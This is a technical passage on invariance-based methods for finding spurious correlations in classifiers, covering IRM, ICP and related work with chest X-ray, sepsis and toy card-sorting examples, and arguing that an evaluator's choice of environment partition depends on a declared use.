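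An evaluator who divides data by origin must still choose which record of origin to use and how finely to divide the data, so she can still be accused of smuggling in the concept the method is meant to find. She can answer this charge by making both choices before training, or by reporting the result for every division she tried. She should justify the division by how the sources differ, for example that the departments use different machines, and not by which feature she hopes to remove.

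### Hospitals with different criteria

The pneumonia study also used different labelling criteria across hospitals. Zech and colleagues took Mount Sinai's labels from written reports and counted a scan as positive when the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which they acknowledge was more liberal than the labelling at the other two hospitals. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates may therefore come from the difference in criteria, which would remain even if the rates were made equal.

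Invariance can then remove part of the concept. Suppose each of two hospitals has 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a dense shadow, 50 a faint haze, 50 some fluid, and 800 nothing unusual. The first hospital diagnoses pneumonia from a shadow or haze, and the second from a shadow or fluid. Both record 150 cases, but haze is always diagnosed as pneumonia at the first hospital and never at the second.

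A representation that distinguishes haze from fluid fails the invariance test, but one that combines them passes, because half of the scans showing haze or fluid are labelled "pneumonia" at each hospital. The resulting classifier identifies shadows as pneumonia with certainty and gives even odds for scans with haze or fluid. It therefore no longer identifies the haze cases, which are a third of what the first hospital calls pneumonia, though the doctors there may have had good reasons to include them.

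There is evidence that real datasets differ in this way. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) studied over 200,000 chest X-rays in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* and concluded that classifiers failed to transfer because the labels changed, not the images. When other groups relabelled some of the NIH scans, the F1 score between their pneumonia labels and the originals was as low as 10%, where 100% means perfect agreement on the positive cases.

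Cohen and colleagues also trained a network with a separate output for each diagnosis in each dataset, and added a penalty that pulled the outputs for the same diagnosis together. This resembles IRM's requirement of a single classifier that suits every environment. But the outputs for some diagnoses, including masses, nodules and fibrosis, did not merge. Cohen and colleagues suggest naming a prediction after its training data, as in "NIH Pneumonia", instead of assuming it matches the user's idea of the disease.

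Poor transfer can thus have two different explanations. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* reports that standard networks did worse on data from a hospital in Hainan than on a public dataset from Guangzhou. The F1 score for viral pneumonia fell by as much as 0.32. The paper concludes that the good results on the public data were spurious. But the Hainan hospital based its diagnoses on laboratory, radiological and clinical evidence together, so its labels may also have followed a different definition of the disease.

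Some diagnoses may have no single definition to recover. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a cancer that doctors diagnose by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. At least 10% of the marrow cells must be a certain kind of plasma cell, but experts disagree about borderline cells. Gitau argues that neither side is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. Merging data from several institutions hides these local conventions, much as shuffling the digits hides who wrote them.

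### Different patients or different care

In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) proved that data do not, in general, show whether two hospitals differ in their patients or in something that affects the label directly. In their example, 30% of patients at the first hospital have sepsis, compared with 70% at the second. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of those without it. A computer flag detects sepsis with a 10% error rate at both. Among flagged patients, 67.6% die at the first hospital and 77.3% at the second, because a flagged patient at the second is more likely to have sepsis.

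The biology is the same at both hospitals, yet the flag's relation to death differs by 9.6 percentage points. The records would be the same if the flag were always right and the second hospital gave worse care to patients in the same condition. More records of the same kind would not help an evaluator choose between these explanations. Equal death rates among flagged patients would not prove that the biology was the same either, because differences in patients and care can cancel out.

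Additional measurements can settle the question if the evaluator can make suitable assumptions about them. One solution is to give every patient a test that captures everything about their condition that affects the outcome. If the condition is either present or absent, two imperfect tests are enough, provided that their errors are independent, their error rates are the same at both hospitals, and the condition is more common at one hospital than at the other. Shahin and colleagues note that laboratory knowledge can support such assumptions. A technician could vouch for the tests without knowing how either hospital treats its patients, so a justification based on the tests need not be circular.

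### Stating what the classifier is for

Dividing the data by hospital does not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. If doctors everywhere use such tubes, the tube is a stable feature across hospitals. But patients arriving at an emergency department don't have one yet, so a classifier that looks for tubes would miss the people who most need a diagnosis.

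What makes the tube objectionable is the intended use. Bottou's definition of a spurious correlation already refers to use: it is one that we do not expect to hold "in future use cases". An evaluator can make this explicit by listing the conditions in which the classifier must work and the largest error she will accept. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of conditions and $\tau$ is the limit, the classifier $f$ must satisfy

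$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{U}} R^e(f) \leq \tau.$$

She then calls a correlation spurious if relying on it makes the classifier break this limit somewhere in $\mathcal{U}$. Arjovsky and colleagues set an aim of similar form for IRM, but they take the maximum over all possible environments, including one in which someone switches off the Sun. With a declared use, the evaluator has to say which environments matter.

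Invariance methods can be useful here because she may have no data from some of the conditions on her list. Bottou compares them with robust training, which minimises the largest error in any training environment. That guarantees a maximum error only for mixtures of those environments. In Colored MNIST, colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so mixtures cover only rates between these two. The test environment, where colour is right 10% of the time, is eight times the first minus seven times the second:

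$$8 \times 0.8 - 7 \times 0.9 = 0.1.$$

The same weights apply to the whole distribution of images and labels, because only the colour error rate differs between environments. So if the slope of the risk is zero in both training environments, it is also zero in the test environment. Negative weights don't invalidate this calculation, though they do invalidate the guarantee from robust training.

An evaluator who declares a use for her classifier concedes that her choice of environments presupposes the concept. If she requires the classifier to recognise cows on beaches, she has decided before training that it must not depend on grass. This is no more objectionable than an engineer's decision that a bridge must carry lorries. Users can examine her conditions and object that they omit something they need, and she can test whether the classifier meets them. She can accept the conclusion of the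 circularity argument because she no longer offers the result as independent evidence about what a cow is.

Her reasons for the list may not be viciously circular either. An emergency doctor can know that patients arrive before treatment without knowing how a collapsed lung looks on a scan. This justifies testing on scans without tubes, but it doesn't show that everything the classifier then relies on belongs to the concept of a collapsed lung.

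The evaluator therefore gives up the claim to have discovered the concept. A historian who wants to count past cases of collapsed lung in a hospital's archive might be happy with a classifier that detects tubes, but an emergency doctor needs a different one. Both classifiers may meet their stated requirements, but "collapsed lung" means the same thing in the emergency department and the archive. Similarly, a probe that tracks only what reference books accept could meet a requirement to work on encyclopedia entries without showing that the model represents truth.

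She can still discover that a feature she had never considered is enough to meet the requirement, or that no available feature is. These are facts about the data and the conditions she listed, and other people can check them even if they would have listed different conditions.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

Researchers often don't state the intended use and appeal to some other standard. For their survey, Bell and Wang independently coded the same 65 papers, then compared interpretations. They identified four grounds on which researchers call a correlation spurious, and found that the same four covered another 222 papers. The table gives the number of papers that used each ground, the corresponding complaint about the metal token, and a partition that would suit that complaint. The partitions are illustrations and do not come from the survey.

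| Ground | Papers, out of 287 | Complaint about the token | A suitable partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 104 | It has nothing to do with pneumonia | By the token's type and position |
| Generalizability | 126 | It fails at new hospitals | By hospital, with equal rates of pneumonia |
| Human-likeness | 53 | A doctor would not use it | By changes that doctors ignore, such as inverted colours |
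| Harmfulness | 80 | It could lead to harmful misdiagnoses | By group of patients, such as age group |

A paper can use more than one ground, and all four count against the token. For other clues, they lead to different conclusions. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, and Zech and colleagues suggest that a network could learn to associate such scans with pneumonia. If the association is the same everywhere, a method that divides the scans by hospital will keep it, so it is acceptable on grounds of generalizability. Someone concerned with relevance would divide the scans by type of scanner and might reject the association. A doctor might use it, since doctors take a patient's general condition into account. But relying on it could harm patients with pneumonia who are well enough to walk to the ordinary scanner, because the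 network would be more likely to miss their pneumonia.

Bell and Wang describe an even clearer conflict in software that detects abusive messages. Abusive messages often mention minority groups, and this correlation is real and stable. A classifier that relies on it will also penalise harmless messages that mention those groups. Collecting messages from more websites would not expose the problem if the correlation held on all of them. Someone has to decide that the harm matters and choose environments accordingly, for example by grouping messages by the people they mention.

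### When an unstable feature is worth using

A declared use can also justify keeping a feature that an invariance method would discard. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, consider a label with two causes, only one of which anyone has recorded:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X.$$

$C_1$ is the unrecorded cause and $X$ is a recorded variable that reflects it without affecting the label. All the causes and noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor based on $C_2$ alone has a mean squared error of 2. Adding $X$ reduces the error to 1.5, because $X$ carries information about $C_1$.

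Whether $X$ remains useful depends on what changes. If the average of $C_1$ shifts, the relation between $X$ and the label changes, but a predictor that uses $X$ still does better than one that doesn't. No set of recorded variables is stable across such shifts, so an invariance method has no set to return. If instead $X$ gains noise of variance $v$, the error with $X$ rises to $1.5 + v/4$, and the evaluator should drop $X$ once $v$ exceeds 2.

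Zuo and Wang's method learns from many environments when to use each variable. In a new environment, it chooses based on the inputs, for example how much they vary, and needs no labels. They tested it on two years of hourly bicycle rentals, treating each day as an environment and predicting demand from the weather. Its mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary least squares and 47.44 for ICP, which kept no variables. A method that adjusted every coefficient to the day did better, at 30.37. On census data about incomes, adapting to each state made almost no difference.

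The evaluator cannot always tell from the inputs which change has occurred. Extra noise in $C_1$ and extra noise in $X$ have the same effect on the recorded inputs, but she should keep $X$ in the first case and, if the noise is large enough, drop it in the second. Zuo and Wang proved that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both. If $X$ is a laboratory measurement of a patient's hidden condition, she would have to find out whether the patients now vary more or the laboratory has become less precise, which she could do by asking the laboratory.

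## Whether a partition can be checked

An evaluator can have a good, non-circular reason for her partition and still be wrong. The archivist who trusts her service records, for example, will get the partition wrong if nobody noticed a worn part. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that could reveal a faulty partition without her having to assume which feature belongs to the intended concept. That evidence might come from the invariance test itself, new data, other partitions, or signs that the classifier has lost something it should have kept.

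### When every set of variables fails

If ICP's assumptions hold, the set of the label's direct causes should pass its test. If every set fails, including the empty one, some assumption is probably false.

Suppose the machines that sort the cards read digits. The first office's machine misreads 25% of high digits and 25% of low ones, and the second office's machine misreads 10% of high digits and 40% of low ones. In both offices, half the digits are high and clerks use the wrong sticker on 15% of cards.

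| Cards | In bin 1, first office | In bin 1, second office |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 50% | 65% |
| High digit | 75% | 90% |
| Red | 85% | 91.3% |
| Red with a high digit | 94.4% | 98.1% |

All four sets fail, so the archivist can tell there is a problem even if she doesn't know what the machines read. If the second machine were evenly worn, as in the earlier example, colour and the empty set would both pass, and she would see no sign of a problem. ICP identifies no causes in either case, so she has to look at which sets failed to tell the cases apart.

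Every set can also fail because a variable is missing. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out that a hidden factor behind both the label and its causes can make even the true set of causes fail. Suppose fertiliser is $X = H + N$ and yield is $Y = X + H$, where $H$ is unrecorded soil quality with variance 1 and $N$ is everything else that affects how much fertiliser farmers use. A regression of yield on fertiliser gives a coefficient of 1.5 where $N$ has variance 1 and 1.25 where it has variance 3, although the true effect is 1 in both places. The variance of yield also changes, from 5 to 7, so the empty set fails too. The equation for yield is the same in both environments, so the evaluator should measure soil quality rather than redraw her partition.

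Sometimes the check misses a fault. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) simulated environments that shift a hidden cause of the label, so that no set of recorded variables should pass. With small samples, ICP still named variables that were not direct causes more often than the intended 5%, but larger samples reduced the error. The type of regression also matters. In an example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, fitting a linear regression to non-linear data makes the true causes fail, and the only set that passes includes an effect of the label.

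Peters and colleagues guarded against such errors in their yeast study. To keep the overall chance of a false prediction at 1% across 1,479 genes, they rejected a set only if its p-value (the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the set were stable) was below about 0.000007. A set could pass this low threshold while fitting the data badly, so they made no prediction unless at least one set had a p-value above 0.1.

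### Stability that ends outside the training data

A feature may pass only because the evaluator has not seen the conditions in which it fails. Kamath and colleagues constructed a series of environments, numbered by a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, in which this happens. In terms of the cards, the error rates are

$$(\text{shape},\ \text{colour}) = \begin{cases} \left(\tfrac{1}{10},\ \tfrac{6\theta}{5}\right) & \text{if } \theta \leq \tfrac14, \\[4pt] \left(\tfrac{6\theta - 1}{5},\ \tfrac{3}{10}\right) & \text{if } \theta > \tfrac14. \end{cases}$$

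| $\theta$ | Shape wrong | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 30% |

$\theta$ could represent the age of the equipment, with the dye fading first and the sorting machines wearing out later. An evaluator whose environments all lie below $\theta = 1/4$ will find that shape is stable and colour is not, even if she has infinitely many environments. Above 1/4, the reverse is true. A classifier based on shape is wrong on 10% of her training cards but on 70% of the cards at $\theta = 0.75$.

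This can happen because the error rates change direction abruptly at 1/4. Kamath and colleagues also proved that almost any two environments are enough for exact IRM to identify the predictors that are stable for all $\theta$, provided that inputs and labels take finitely many values and every probability is an analytic function of $\theta$. An analytic function's values on any short stretch determine the rest, as with a polynomial or a sine wave. For the weaker condition behind IRMv1, their proof requires a continuum of environments.

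Environments below 1/4 can't show whether there is a kink above that value. To rule one out, the evaluator has to know something about the process, such as when the machines are likely to wear out.

A feature can also keep the same relation to the label but become useless for prediction. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the average label is always 0.3 times the feature's value. A predictor based on the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. For the second, the loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.5, because in some environments the feature is nearly always 0 and so gives almost no information. If the training environments come from the low end of that range, IRM selects the second feature, and at the high end its predictor does no better than one that ignores the input. Checking whether the feature's relation to the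 label had changed would not detect this problem, because only the predictor's accuracy changes.

### Testing on a fresh environment

A predictor with low error and a small penalty in training still needs to be tested on new data. When Kamath and colleagues trained many IRMv1 networks on Colored MNIST with squared-error loss, the one that best met the training objective had a notably higher test loss than a predictor that ignores the image.

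Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, propose a test that uses a new environment. Their training method, FMI, starts with an ordinary classifier and assumes it has learned an unwanted feature. It then selects training examples so that the classifier's predictions no longer correlate with the label, and trains a second network on them. EIIL makes the same assumption, but Li and Xie provide a way to check it. They call an environment a validation environment for a feature if the label's distribution given that feature is different there than in training.

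To run the test, the evaluator takes the examples the classifier assigns to one class and counts their true labels in the training environment and in the new one. She then uses a chi-square test to check whether the proportions differ by more than chance would explain, and repeats this for the other classes.

Li and Xie trained a network on Colored MNIST images whose colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time, and tested it on images whose colour disagreed 90% of the time. They used samples of 200 images. If the network relied only on colour, about 180 of 200 images assigned to a class would have that label in the training environment, and about 20 in the new one. The p-value for the ordinary network was close to zero, and those for FMI's network were above 0.05.

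If the test finds no change, Li and Xie recommend keeping the ordinary classifier. In their results, FMI beat ERM with one pair of training environments and did worse with another. When the training environments had colour error rates of 10% and 20% and the test environment had 90%, FMI reached 57.9% accuracy and ERM 10.0%. When the training rates were 20% and 90% and the test rate was 10%, the digit already predicted the label better than colour did in training, and FMI scored 27.0%, compared with 49.9% for ERM. For this second pair, the test correctly gave no reason to reject the ERM classifier.

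The test is weak when the new environment resembles the old one. It usually did not reject the ordinary network when colour disagreed with the label 80% of the time in training and 70% in the new environment. In training, predicting the opposite of what colour indicated was right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the digit, so the network had probably learned to use colour, and the test usually failed to detect this.

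A rejection can also mislead, because Li and Xie assume that labels are equally noisy in every environment. Suppose the new labels are wrong 40% of the time instead of 25%. Shape then matches the label on 60% of images instead of 75%, and a test with 200 images would usually reject shape. So the test can show that the relation between a feature and the label has changed, but not whether the feature or the labelling caused the change. The labelling instructions might help the evaluator decide which.

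### Partitions chosen for unrelated reasons

Two partitions that select the same feature support it more strongly than one does, but only if their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose the archivist thinks the machines are equally likely to read shape or colour, and that any partition she uses has an 80% chance of selecting the right feature. If she divides the cards by office and the method selects shape, the probability that the machines read shape is 80%. If she also divides them by dye batch, gets the same answer, and the two partitions err independently, the probability rises to 94%. It stays at 80% if one partition is wrong exactly when the other is.

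Two partitions with different names may not be independent. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, so dividing those scans by department or by manufacturer gives the same groups. Dividing X-rays by hospital and by year gives different groups, but if one faulty program produced all the labels, both partitions contain its errors. An evaluator can learn about such connections from the people who kept the records.

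Disagreement between partitions can be more useful than agreement. Suppose the machines read digits and one is worn, so that shape matches the label on 80% of cards in one office and 70% in the other. Both dye batches are spread evenly over the offices, and colour matches the label on 80% of cards in one batch and 90% in the other. Dividing by office makes colour stable at 85%, while dividing by batch makes shape stable at 75%. If both partitions were valid, the feature the machines read would be stable under both, but neither feature is. So the archivist knows that at least one partition is faulty, though not which one, and has a reason to have the machines inspected.

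Checking whether partitions agree won't detect a spurious feature that is stable under every available partition. If doctors everywhere use chest tubes, an invariance method will accept the tube as a predictor whether the scans are divided by hospital, year or scanner.

### Signs that the classifier has lost too much

A partition can also cause trouble by making the method discard part of the intended concept. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call a related problem over-invariance. Let $Z$ be all the invariant features and $O$ a subset of them. The subset is over-invariant if

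$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[Y \mid O] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[Y \mid Z] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y \mid O] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y \mid Z].$$

For example, if every cow in the training photographs has horns and no camel does, horns predict the label as well as horns and body shape together. A classifier that uses only horns will fail on hornless cows. Because the definition refers to the test data, an evaluator can't confirm over-invariance from the training environments alone.

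Wang and colleagues looked for it in a simulation with eight invariant features and eight spurious ones. The spurious features pointed to the right label 70% of the time in training and 30% in the test. They trained networks with IRMv1 and with VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. They then set all but a few inputs to zero and measured how strongly the networks' representations responded to those few. The networks responded much more weakly to some invariant features than to others.

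This is only weak evidence of harm. The most precise invariant features each averaged 10 for one label and −10 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so any one of them was enough to identify the label. A network could ignore the other invariant features without losing accuracy, and one trained without a penalty might also ignore them.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits from Colored MNIST and tested them on grey ones, where only shape can help. ERM scored 70.7% and IRM 66.7%, even though IRM did far better on coloured digits when the link between colour and label was reversed. ERM had apparently learned more about shape than IRM but still relied mainly on colour when it was available.

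A low score on grey digits doesn't necessarily mean that the partition is bad. The environments in Colored MNIST keep shape stable, so IRM's loss of four points must have another cause, such as the strength of the penalty. The evaluator also has to know that colour is the feature to remove. If she doesn't know which feature to remove, she could photograph cows and camels against a plain wall and check whether the classifier still recognises them.

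To reduce over-invariance, Wang and colleagues add a training objective that rewards a network for representing two altered copies of an example similarly and different examples differently, which encourages it to retain more detail. On grey digits, this raised IRM's score by only 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. It helped more on graphs where the network had to recognise a small pattern attached to a misleading background. When pattern and background were most strongly correlated, one type of network's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 66.9%.

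On a language task with unfamiliar kinds of text, the full method scored 59.2% and IRM scored 55.5%. But a version without an invariance penalty scored 57.1%, so some of the gain probably came from better training in general rather than from restoring what invariance had removed.

### Why A and B both survive

Partitions A and B can both pass all of these checks, even though shape passes the invariance test under A and colour passes it under B. For A, a third office might have more careful clerks, so that colour matches 95% of labels while shape still matches 75%, which would confirm A's answer. For B, shape might match 60% of labels in the third office while colour still matches 85%, which would confirm B's answer. In each archive, dividing the cards by week could give the same answer as dividing them by office.

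Looking for lost features doesn't separate them either, because each classifier has kept everything its own concept requires. If the archivist covers the stickers, the classifier trained under A is still right on 75% of the cards, the best possible from shape alone. If she covers the digits, the classifier trained under B is right on 85%, the best possible from colour alone.

The archivist can therefore use the checks to reject a partition, but not to select the intended concept. Selecting the concept still requires the mechanic's evidence or a decision about what the classifier is for.

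### Revising the partition and the concept in rounds

When a check fails, the evaluator can revise her partition, her view of the concept, or both, and try again. Whether she learns anything depends on how she chooses the revision.

| Office | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% |

Neither feature is stable across all four offices. An archivist who expects shape to be stable might decide that the machines in offices 3 and 4 are faulty. If she drops those offices, shape is stable at 80% and colour varies. A colleague who expects colour to be stable might blame the machines in offices 2 and 4. If he drops those, colour is stable at 80% and shape varies. Like the two people who sorted the cards by hand, each finds only what they already believed.

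A mechanic's inspection could settle the matter, and it could show either archivist to be wrong. If he finds worn parts in offices 3 and 4, dropping those offices leaves shape as the stable feature. If he finds them in offices 1 and 3, dropping those offices leaves colour, which is stable at 90%.

Without a mechanic, they could use a rule that Peters and colleagues suggest for when a few environments may have disturbed the label. The evaluator decides in advance how many environments might be faulty, and accepts a set of variables if it is stable after leaving out at most that many. With four offices and two possible faults, shape and colour both pass, so ICP correctly names neither.

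A fresh environment also stops being fresh once the evaluator has used it to choose a revision. Suppose each bad partition has a 10% chance of passing a check by luck. If she tries twenty bad partitions and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. She should therefore set some environments aside and use them only after she has stopped revising.

Sometimes she should revise the concept instead. Suppose the method again rejects a mark that the radiologist took for a sign of pneumonia, but this time the hospitals apply the same written criteria to similar patients, and a hospital she had set aside gives the same result. She has good reason to stop relying on the mark. If she finds instead that the hospitals use two definitions of pneumonia, she may have to replace her concept with two and test each against the hospitals that use it.
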